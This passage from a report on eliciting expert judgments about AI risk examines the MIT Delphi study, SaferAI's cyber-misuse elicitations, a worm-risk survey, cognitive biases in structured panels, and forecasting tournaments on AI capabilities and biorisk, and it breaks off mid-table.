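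The experts did this twice. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and companies carry on as they are without any new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe by late 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five with the highest average severity:

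| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the experts might be from the truth. The order within the top five also means little, since their average severities range only from 3.44 to 3.49.

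### What a 10% chance of catastrophe means here

An outcome counts as catastrophic if it reaches the top level for any one kind of harm, so the 10% figure is not the chance of a million deaths. The financial threshold of $100 billion is much easier to reach than the threshold of one million deaths. If the two were equivalent, each death would count for only $100,000. An expert who expected a wave of ransomware to cost $150 billion and kill nobody could reasonably put it in the top level. The researchers acknowledge that the thresholds may not match, and give the example of permanent authoritarian rule, which might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

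The scale also has a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. The researchers originally started the catastrophic level at $10 billion, but six experts who tested the survey said this was too low, since some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The researchers then raised the lower limit of the catastrophic level without raising the upper limit of the severe level.

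Adding up the separate risks can also mislead. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the catastrophes mostly happened together, it could be as low as about 22%, the study's highest figure for any single risk. The researchers didn't ask about this combined chance, and they expect the risks to be correlated. Some risks also overlap, so an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Splitting a question into many parts can also inflate the total, as it did for the British intelligence analysts.

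MIT's public web page on the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says that 18 of the 24 risk areas "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe before adding that this is what experts judged. The paper describes the figures more cautiously, as summaries of what experts believe. It calls 10% a convenient reference point and notes that small changes to the scale could move some risks above or below it.

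### Who answered

The experts partly selected themselves. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database or on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or joined through professional networks. Everyone needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. People who worry about AI are more likely to go into this work, and perhaps more likely to answer a long survey about it, so the panel may be more worried than AI experts in general. About 79% of the experts were from Europe or North America, and only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company.

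Letting experts choose which risks to rate could add to the problem, because people may be especially worried about the risks they study. One question avoided this by asking all 272 experts to pick their top three concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by power centralisation with 24%, and both ranked high by severity too. But overreliance on AI was the eighth most common concern and 20th by severity. The researchers suggest that experts may find risks outside their own field more salient, or may care about things the severity scale doesn't capture.

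The study did not test the severity ratings for consensus, and the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. The averages don't show this spread, but the researchers have published their data, so readers can see how far individual experts differed.

Experts also rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. They considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable, and gave developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies the most responsibility. They agreed much more on these ratings, at least about who belonged at the top and bottom. But responsibility is largely a moral and political question, so later events couldn't show whether the panel was well calibrated on it.

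Each risk required 38 entries: ten severity figures, 14 ratings of actors and 14 ratings of industries. An expert who rated the average number of risks therefore had roughly 320 entries to make. In later rounds, the researchers filled in each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easiest to leave them unchanged. They left the risk to AI systems' own welfare out of their main charts, because experts struggled to fit it to a scale built around harm to people.

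### One procedure, two answers

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked a much narrower question. If a criminal group has already tricked its way into a large company's systems, how likely is it to succeed in creating and installing malware there with help from an AI model? The researchers, most of them at SaferAI, wanted to link scores on a hacking benchmark to the chance of real harm.

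A two-hour online workshop used a shortened version of IDEA. The experts looked at five hacking puzzles, which the fastest human teams had solved in times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read about it and write down a private estimate, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half minutes to revise. Everyone started from a baseline of 25%, which forecasters in another study had given as the group's chance of success without AI.

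The researchers split the experts into two groups and mixed public and private employers in each. These are the averages of the individual estimates they published:

| Fastest human team's time | Group A, before → after discussion | Group B, before → after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30% → 28% | 42% → 27% |
| 42 minutes | 43% → 42% | 27% → 28% |
| 123 minutes | 40% → 39% | 30% → 30% |
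| 244 minutes | 52% → 58% | 34% → 33% |
| 330 minutes | 70% → 72% | 38% → 38% |

By the last puzzle, everyone in Group A said 70% or 75%, and everyone in Group B said 38%. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that could solve such hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B reasoned that real attacks are messier than neat, self-contained puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use an AI model well.

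It is unclear whether the discussions caused the split. The groups almost agreed after the first puzzle, and the gap appeared in their private estimates for the second, before they had discussed it. Either the first discussion had already made their views diverge, or the groups happened to contain people with different views. There is some evidence that discussion influenced later estimates. On the fourth puzzle, the lowest estimate in Group A rose from 40% to 55%, close to the other two. On the fifth, a member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to focus less on how hard the puzzle was and more on whether it was "representative of a real network environment".

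Discussion also seems to have corrected at least one stray answer, when a member of Group B changed an estimate for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30%. But the later convergence wasn't a matter of correcting mistakes, since both groups had a sensible argument and neither heard the other's. If only Group B had met, the study would have reported 38% with perfect agreement. Answering privately after a discussion means people don't have to conform in public, but they still won't have heard arguments that nobody in their group made.

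Pooling the groups' estimates doesn't solve this. The average of the five final estimates is 58%, which nobody believed, and the median is 70% only because Group A had one more member. The disagreement is the most useful result because it identifies a question researchers could investigate, namely how well success at puzzles predicts success in real attacks. Murray and colleagues recommend testing this more directly, for example by comparing how people perform realistic tasks with and without AI.

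The final estimates come from only five people, three in Group A and two in Group B. Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted, but two couldn't attend and two left after an hour. The researchers then removed the answers of two more who had misunderstood the question. Participants also said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty had influenced them to raise their estimates each time. Several asked for details missing from the question, such as how strong the company's defences were and how long the attackers had.

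The results are also out of date. The study estimated that models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%. GPT-4o solved about 12% of the benchmark's puzzles in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half the following year.

### Fifty estimates per expert

SaferAI's next study gave experts more time and asked much more of them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types of cyberattack. They ran a human panel on one of these, ransomware attacks by an organised criminal group on small and medium-sized firms. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part.

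The model multiplies SaferAI's usual factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of completing each step, and the damage. The experts estimated ten quantities, each at five levels of AI capability. In each of two private rounds, they gave IDEA's usual four figures, and their reasons, for all 50 estimates. Experienced forecasters led an online discussion between the rounds. Each expert gave 400 numbers for one type of attack, and the researchers say such a process takes weeks or months. For the other eight types, the researchers used language models to simulate the experts.

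The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't exceed 100%, while an estimate of damage has no upper limit. The quantities matter at least as much to the total. If one expert expects ten times as many attacks as another and they agree on everything else, their totals will differ tenfold.

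The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as people might if they knew their view was unusual. The correlation varied by expert from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. The low correlations suggest that some experts' ranges are a poor guide to how uncertain they should be, though the check doesn't measure calibration, because the whole group could be wrong.

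A few answers were odd. One expert gave a figure a third of the baseline they had been told to start from, and another gave the same estimate at every level of AI capability. They may have had good reasons, but they had 50 estimates to make, so fatigue or inattention is also plausible.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact totals for now. They also acknowledge that their method can't handle a wholly new kind of AI-enabled attack, which would need a different approach.

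### A survey about computer worms

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimated the risk both as a whole and in parts. A worm is malware that spreads by itself from computer to computer. They estimate that the two worst recent worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, which struck in 2017, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, respectively. They argue that the main obstacle to launching another is developing an unusually powerful way to break into widely used software.

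They worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered the first wave in the summer of 2025, and four experts and 13 superforecasters answered the second around the end of the year. Participants were paid about $700 on average and read a 16-page briefing that left out the researchers' estimates to avoid anchoring.

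They compared a situation in which AI stops improving with one in which a study finds that AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers overcome the main obstacle with three months of full-time work. For each of five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most powerful states, respondents estimated how likely the class was to be able to launch a damaging worm and how likely someone in it was to be willing to. The authors supplied the damage estimate themselves.

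Multiplying ability by willingness gives each class's chance of attacking in a year, *p*. The chance that at least one class attacks is:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)

Suppose the five chances are 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. The chance of an attack is then about 18%, and if an attack would cost $10 billion, the expected damage is $1.8 billion. If AI raised the two lowest chances to 20% each, the chance of an attack would be about 46% and the expected damage would be $4.6 billion, an increase of $2.8 billion due to AI.

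With the respondents' real answers, the model implied that AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Respondents also estimated the total risk directly. Their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled with the improved AI, and their median estimate of total damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

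So the two methods broadly agreed that the risk would rise several times over. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the methods weren't independent, because many of the same people answered both sets of questions after reading the same briefing. They also measured slightly different things, since the model covers only the first major attack and the direct question covers every attack in the year.

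Respondents agreed much less about the parts, differing widely on how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers were. They never discussed these differences, and Halstead and Righetti suggest that a future version could use the Delphi method. Halstead and Righetti would also share their full report next time, including their own estimates. That would make disagreements easier to understand but would remove the protection against anchoring that the shorter briefing provided.

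### Should experts estimate the parts or the total?

One objection to SaferAI's method is that multiplying estimates of many separate factors may be less informative than asking experts how much total damage they expect, because the factors affect each other in ways a simple product leaves out. For example, if AI makes ransomware more profitable, more gangs will take it up. If firms start losing more money, they will improve their defences, and governments may step in. An expert estimating total damage can take these effects into account, at least roughly, but an expert estimating the chance of completing a particular step can't.

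The objection also applies when experts agree. They may agree on every part and still disagree about the total, in which case they must disagree with the model that combines the parts. If experts were asked only about the parts, the study would miss this disagreement, and its total would depend heavily on a structure the organisers chose.

SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to think about, and that some older research, none of it about AI, found that people judge better when they break a problem down. They also worry that experts asked about total damage would imagine different scenarios without realising it. Above all, a single total doesn't show where the risk comes from, so it doesn't help a company decide whether to work on phishing or on backups. They concede that their models treat the parts as independent and don't capture how attackers and defenders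 react to each other, and that they don't know whether multiplying the parts cancels the benefit of asking narrower questions. They would like to use both methods and compare the results.

Errors in individual factors can compound. If an expert overestimates each of ten factors by 10%, the product is about 2.6 times the correct value. Errors in different directions partly cancel out, but an expert who is pessimistic about one step is probably pessimistic about others. SaferAI's simulations therefore draw all the factors from one expert at a time instead of mixing experts' answers. Halstead and Righetti chose a simpler model partly because extra factors add errors and give researchers more choices that are hard for others to check.

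Experts at the malware workshop interpreted even a single step in different ways, which weakens SaferAI's point about narrow questions. The most practical approach so far is the worm survey's, which is to ask about both the individual steps and the overall outcome. Asking directly about the outcome adds little work, and organisers could tell from a large gap between the two results that experts don't accept their model. Neither method has been shown to be more accurate for AI risks.

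### What open-ended workshops leave behind

One of the best-known open-ended workshops on AI risk took place in Oxford in February 2017, well before today's frontier models. Researchers spent two days discussing how people might misuse AI. A year later, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which grew out of the meeting. The report groups threats into digital, physical and political ones and illustrates them with short stories, including one about a cleaning robot that carries a bomb into a finance ministry.

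Some of these hazards were already known. For instance, security researchers had demonstrated automated phishing on Twitter in 2016. The report largely brought together threats that different specialists had studied separately. It doesn't specify which scenarios came from the workshop and which from the year of writing that followed, so it is hard to say how much the meeting contributed.

The British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 included roundtables on misuse, unpredictable advances in AI, loss of control, and the effects of AI on society. The organisers chose these themes, so the discussions were open-ended only within them, and the main hazards were already familiar. The government published short summaries by the chairs, which record the main points of each discussion but not what each participant thought before or after it.

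More recently, Jackson and colleagues' 2026 paper on AI risk modelling drew on a workshop of 22 experts. The workshop discussed problems with risk models, so it doesn't test how many hazards a free discussion can find. But it concluded that many models may give only lower bounds, which is the kind of point that SaferAI's 50 questions did not allow for.

No published study seems to have put the same question about frontier AI to both a structured panel and an open-ended workshop. The worm survey compared two kinds of structured question, and the malware workshop ran one procedure twice. Comparing separate studies is not an adequate substitute, because they differ in their subjects, their experts and the AI models available at the time.

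Even a rough comparison would be difficult because the records differ. The malware workshop's table of estimates shows that two groups reached different answers. The published accounts of the Oxford and Bletchley Park meetings don't show whether participants split in the same way.

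## What do experts add when they depart from the questions?

Participants in SaferAI's malware workshop asked about the company's defences, although the organisers wanted only probabilities. These were off-script contributions, which means anything an expert offers that the set questions did not ask for. Such remarks can affect different parts of an assessment. Suppose a panel has to estimate how much more small firms will lose to ransomware in the year after a new AI model comes out:

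| Contribution | What an expert might say | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| A missing hazard | "The same model could help someone shut down a water plant." | The list of hazards |
| A missing cause | "Insurers will stop covering small firms, so fewer will recover." | The account of how the harm happens |
| An objection to the question | "Do losses include lost business, or only ransoms?" | The wording, and perhaps every answer so far |
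| A reason to distrust the exercise | "We have all read the same security company's report." | How far anyone should rely on the result |

The expert who expects insurers to pull out can give a higher figure, but anyone who sees only the panel's average won't learn that expert's reason. Another expert, who distrusts the shared report, may have no better figure to give.

Doubts about the whole exercise can still matter more than any single estimate. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a large study of reactor safety that included an estimate of the chance of a core melt. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) recounts that a review committee was later certain the study's ranges were too narrow but couldn't say by how much. Its reasons included inadequate data and poor statistics. The committee's warning was useful even without a corrected range.

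### Half a chart

Reactor safety analysts often use fault trees, diagrams that start from a failure and branch out into its possible causes. In an experiment published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when part of a fault tree is missing. They showed students a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, ignition, fuel, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

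Other students saw only three of the named branches, plus "all other problems". One version left out the starting system, ignition and mischief. People with the full chart had attributed 39% of failures to those three branches and 7.8% to "all other problems". If the students with the shorter chart had fully accounted for the missing branches, they would have put 46.8% under "all other problems". They put only about twice the original 7.8% there. More than 30 of the 39 percentage points went to the battery, fuel and engine branches, which were still on the chart.

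A second study replicated this result and also found that people who saw a shortened chart thought cars were less likely to fail to start. Professional mechanics, with an average of about 15 years' experience, were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. In 1988, Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo reported a similar bias among managers in the hospitality industry.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, consider three explanations. People may not think of causes that aren't on the chart. They may be unsure where a cause belongs, such as a corroded battery cable that stops the starter from working, and file it under a named branch. Or they may trust whoever drew the chart to have included the main causes. Organisers could respond by prompting people for more causes, defining the branches more clearly, or saying that the chart is incomplete.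 Saying so may not help much on its own, since the original instructions already said that the named categories probably didn't cover everything.

Even people who know a subject well can therefore overlook what a list leaves out. The experimenters could measure this effect because they knew what they had removed from the list. A panel that assigns a small probability to "other" on a list of AI risks may have good reasons, or it may not be thinking about what is missing.

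### Forgetting one's own objectives

Organisers could avoid the influence of a chart by giving experts a blank page, but people often fail to recall things they know. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) found this in *Generating Objectives* even when they asked people about their own objectives. Business students first listed everything that mattered to them in choosing a business school or a summer internship. They then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and marked which of these they had already listed.

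| Decision | Students | Relevant objectives named unprompted | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business school | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school (second study) | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Internship | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

(The objectives are averages per student.)

Students failed to name more than half of the objectives they later called relevant. In the second study, students ranked their objectives a week later, and 35% ranked first an objective they had failed to name. The internship students did no better, even though they were making a real choice at the time and had a week to think about it, with a reminder halfway through.

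The internship students gave the extra items they ticked an average importance of 6.8 out of 9, compared with 7.4 for the objectives they had named themselves. They gave only 2.9 to "allows me to mentor other employees", an objective that the researchers had added as a check. These ratings make it less likely that students ticked extra items just to look thorough, since they should have considered such items unimportant. The master list may still have created some concerns instead of reminding students of ones they already had.

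Keeney found a similar pattern at Seagate Software, a company formed from about a dozen acquisitions. He interviewed 12 executives about its objectives for roughly an hour each, prompted them with topics such as customers and shareholders, and let them revise their lists afterwards. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the executives agreed that it represented what the company wanted to achieve. On average, each had named only 14 of them, and no more than nine executives had named any one objective. Only one executive mentioned being a good corporate citizen, so a rule that kept only points raised by several people would have dropped that objective.

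These studies were about objectives rather than hazards, but they are evidence against relying on free recall alone. If people forget half of what they want from an internship, experts could easily forget hazards they would recognise on somebody else's list.

In a follow-up, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) attribute the omissions to people not thinking broadly enough about the range of objectives, or deeply enough within it. They tried several remedies. Giving people the names of categories produced more objectives without lowering their quality, and so did warning them that important objectives were missing while challenging them to do better. For a panel on AI risk, the warning has the advantage of not suggesting where to look. Category names might leave out a whole area, as the shortened car charts did.

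### Real and assigned dissent

Organisers can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the group. In an experiment published in 2001 by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues, groups came up with more and better solutions when they faced someone who really disagreed than when they faced a devil's advocate. This was true even when the group knew that the devil's advocate personally held the view they argued for. In related work from the same year, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of further arguments for their original position.

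Other research is more favorable to devil's advocates. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocates led to better decisions than an expert's advice alone. In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported that an assigned devil's advocate could make groups less biased in the information they looked for, but that real disagreement worked better.

None of these studies measured whether groups found unlisted hazards, but they still give organisers a reason to invite someone who doubts the panel's premises instead of asking someone who accepts them to play the doubter. For instance, an expert who thinks hacking puzzles reveal little about real attacks will probably know more specific objections than a colleague who has just been assigned to argue that view.

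### Rating a risk that didn't fit the scale

The low ratings for AI welfare in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT Delphi study, are easy to misread without the experts' comments. The item covered the ethical treatment of AI systems that might be sentient, and 48 of the 272 experts said they knew about the subject. The severity scale didn't cover harm to an AI system, so experts were told to use the column on human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate. The column's top level describes a human rights catastrophe affecting millions of people across continents, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be for software that anyone can copy.

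The ratings alone suggest that experts thought AI welfare mattered less than most other risks, but the scale can't express the view one expert gave in writing. This expert wrote that the risk was almost certainly nothing, but that if AI systems could suffer, the suffering might be many orders of magnitude worse than that of all factory farming. Suppose someone gives a one-in-a-million chance to the worst of the five severity levels and puts the rest on the lowest. The average severity is 0.999999 × 1 + 0.000001 × 5 = 1.000004, practically the same as for someone who sees no risk at all.

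Another expert distinguished the risk that people would mistreat AI systems that can be harmed from the risk that people would make damaging decisions because they wrongly believed AI systems can be harmed. This expert thought current systems very probably had no welfare to protect, but expected confused decisions to cause some harm. Experts also had different harms in mind when they rated who was responsible. Some considered harm to AI systems and others considered harm to humans, so averaging their ratings combines answers to different questions.

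The researchers left AI welfare out of their main figures, reported its ratings separately, and warned readers not to take low scores as a sign that the risk is unimportant. This was sensible, but they weren't consistent. In their abstract, they included AI welfare when they said that experts gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The comments helped readers interpret the answers but didn't improve the answers themselves.

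Experts also made useful points about other risks. One asked whether harm from AI that works less well for some groups should be measured in absolute terms or against what would happen without AI. The expert's example was a formula for estimating kidney function that performs worse for some patients, who then miss out on transplants. If the alternative is an expensive test that those patients couldn't get, it is unclear how many of the resulting deaths to blame on the formula. Another expert named an easily overlooked cause of discrimination. Cloud providers set the price of tools that check for bias, so developers may skip the checks because they cost too much.

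Some objections are easier to answer. One expert asked for an extra category for people who are refused a loan or a job because of a biased AI system. The survey already had a category for people affected by AI decisions, so the expert may have missed it or found its definition unclear. Organisers need to check such remarks against the survey before changing it.

### What digressions cost

If ten experts each raise one unexpected point in a two-hour meeting and the group spends five minutes on each, the digressions take up 50 minutes of everyone's time. Some of those points will be worth more than the planned discussion, but nobody can be sure in advance which ones.

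A striking story can also make an improbable event seem likely. Leading researchers in recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, publicly raised the remote possibility that newly created organisms could escape and contaminate the outside world, and soon regretted it. Slovic and colleagues quote an account in which scarier scenarios got wider publicity and people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

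In other studies that Slovic and colleagues describe, students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, although stroke killed about 11 times as many people. The errors closely matched newspaper coverage, though the newspapers may have reflected what people already thought important. If a panel hears a detailed story about an AI-made plague just before estimating the chance of one, the story could raise the estimate without adding any evidence.

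Free discussion also gives more influence to people who sound confident, and confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy. When people were asked to choose the more common of two causes of death, they were right only 73% of the time on answers where they put their odds of being right at 100 to 1. On answers where they put the odds at a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time. These people weren't experts on mortality, but their results are a reason to ask a confident speaker for evidence before letting a digression change the panel's estimates.

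### Keeping both the remarks and the numbers

Organisers can record off-script contributions and still compare the experts' answers. The simplest way is to ask for written reasons alongside each number, as the MIT researchers did. They published three to five excerpts for each risk, favouring comments that reflected a pattern across several experts. This shows typical reasoning well but is a poor way to find a hazard that only one person noticed. It would help to log unusual remarks separately and note whether each concerns a hazard, a cause, the question or the whole exercise.

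Organisers could also add an "other" category with its own probability. The MIT survey's 24 risks didn't include one, so experts had no set place to record the probability of an unlisted danger. The car experiment suggests that people will give such a category too low a probability, but organisers could ask experts to write down what might belong in it before they give a number. They could also show a random half of the panel a list with a few known risks removed. If the probability of "other" barely rises in that half, organisers should be wary of a low figure from the experts who saw the full list.

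Objections to a question's wording are easiest to address before anyone gives a final estimate. The MIT researchers had their testers think aloud as they completed a draft of the survey, and the Great Barrier Reef team reworded questions between private rounds. If a question changes, everyone needs to answer the new version, because the old answers may no longer mean the same thing. Organisers who also want to compare results with an earlier study can keep the original question and add the new one beside it. For AI welfare, the organisers could have kept the original item and added one question about harm to AI systems and another about harm to people from mistaken beliefs about those systems.

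## How accurate are expert judgments about frontier AI, and can models replace the panel?

Researchers can already check some judgments about frontier AI against benchmark results, companies' reported revenue, and the FBI's totals of reported cybercrime losses. A forecast that AI has a 3% chance of wiping out humanity by 2100 is much harder to check. If humanity is wiped out, no one will be left to check the forecast, and if it survives, the true chance could still have been 0.1% or 30%.

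### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. They answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade each other.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were about 12% and 2%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

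Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened on four AI questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
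| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI progress surprised both groups, but superforecasters more than experts. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, and there they were wrong. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because they were more optimistic about technology in general.

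Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy a lot, though it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

### Forecasts since the tournament

Other forecasts of AI capabilities have also usually been too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the Hypermind platform underestimated benchmark scores by the widest margins, while Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. Machine learning researchers improved in the second year, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

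In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its regular panel, to predict how long a software task AI would be able to handle by the end of the year. The evaluation group METR measures this as the time a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median prediction of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

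*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives more examples of forecasts that underestimated AI progress. Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, predicted in 2025 that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but AI did so in less than two years.

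Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now, and Todd finds that they were right. This matters for risk estimates because people can badly underestimate what AI can do without underestimating how quickly it changes the world. For example, someone who was wrong about FrontierMath may still be right that ransomware gangs adopt new tools slowly.

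### Eight weeks of argument

The tournament left open whether the two sides disagreed because they hadn't understood each other. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in a follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The study recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all experts, referred by staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts.

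The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median worried participant spent 31. The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
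| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, but not entirely because of the discussion. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention policymakers and the public were paying to AI after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

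The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would reduce their disagreement. The best one was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The effect is small partly because people expect most of the answers they get. Suppose someone starts at 25% and would drop to 6.2% if an event happened, but gives it only a 20% chance. If it doesn't happen, they rise only to 29.7%.

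Both groups thought AI would very probably surpass humans at most economically relevant mental work by 2100 (medians of 88% and 90%). They also gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. They disagreed mainly about speed. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. A forecasting question about 2030 seems unlikely to settle which starting point is better.

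The institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so they may have been harder to persuade than a typical panel. But they had far more discussion than most panels have time for, and the worried group's median estimate still ended up more than 150 times the sceptics'.

### A biorisk forecast that was already out of date

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The question was about the risk in 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

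The median expert put the baseline risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. If these risks stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one epidemic would be about 3% at the baseline rate and 14% at the higher rate. With safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, the median estimate fell back to 0.4% a year.

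The median respondent didn't expect models to match virologists on the test until after 2030. The researchers then measured the virologists' performance and found that existing models had already matched it.

The researchers had asked for the risk both with and without the capabilities, so the study was still useful despite the late forecast. Readers who knew about the test result could give more weight to the higher estimate. With only one overall figure, they couldn't have separated the experts' views about epidemics from their mistaken timing.

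But replacing 0.3% with 1.5% would be too simple, because an expert who expected the virology result in the 2030s may have imagined that AI would also be much better at planning and practical laboratory work by then. In that case, 1.5% reflects all of these advances together, not the effect of passing one test. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) illustrates the same problem using elections. If voters turn to the Democrats because the economy is already bad, a Democratic win will tend to coincide with a bad economy even if it does nothing to cause one.

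The test result showed that the respondents were wrong about a capability, but not whether 1.5% is too high or too low. One year without an epidemic would be little evidence either way.

### Different catastrophes, different numbers

In the MIT Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The tournament defined catastrophe very differently, so its much lower figures can't be compared directly with these. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes LEAP's mid-2026 survey, in which experts answered questions about both a huge catastrophe and a much smaller one.

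| Study | What counts | By | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 12% |
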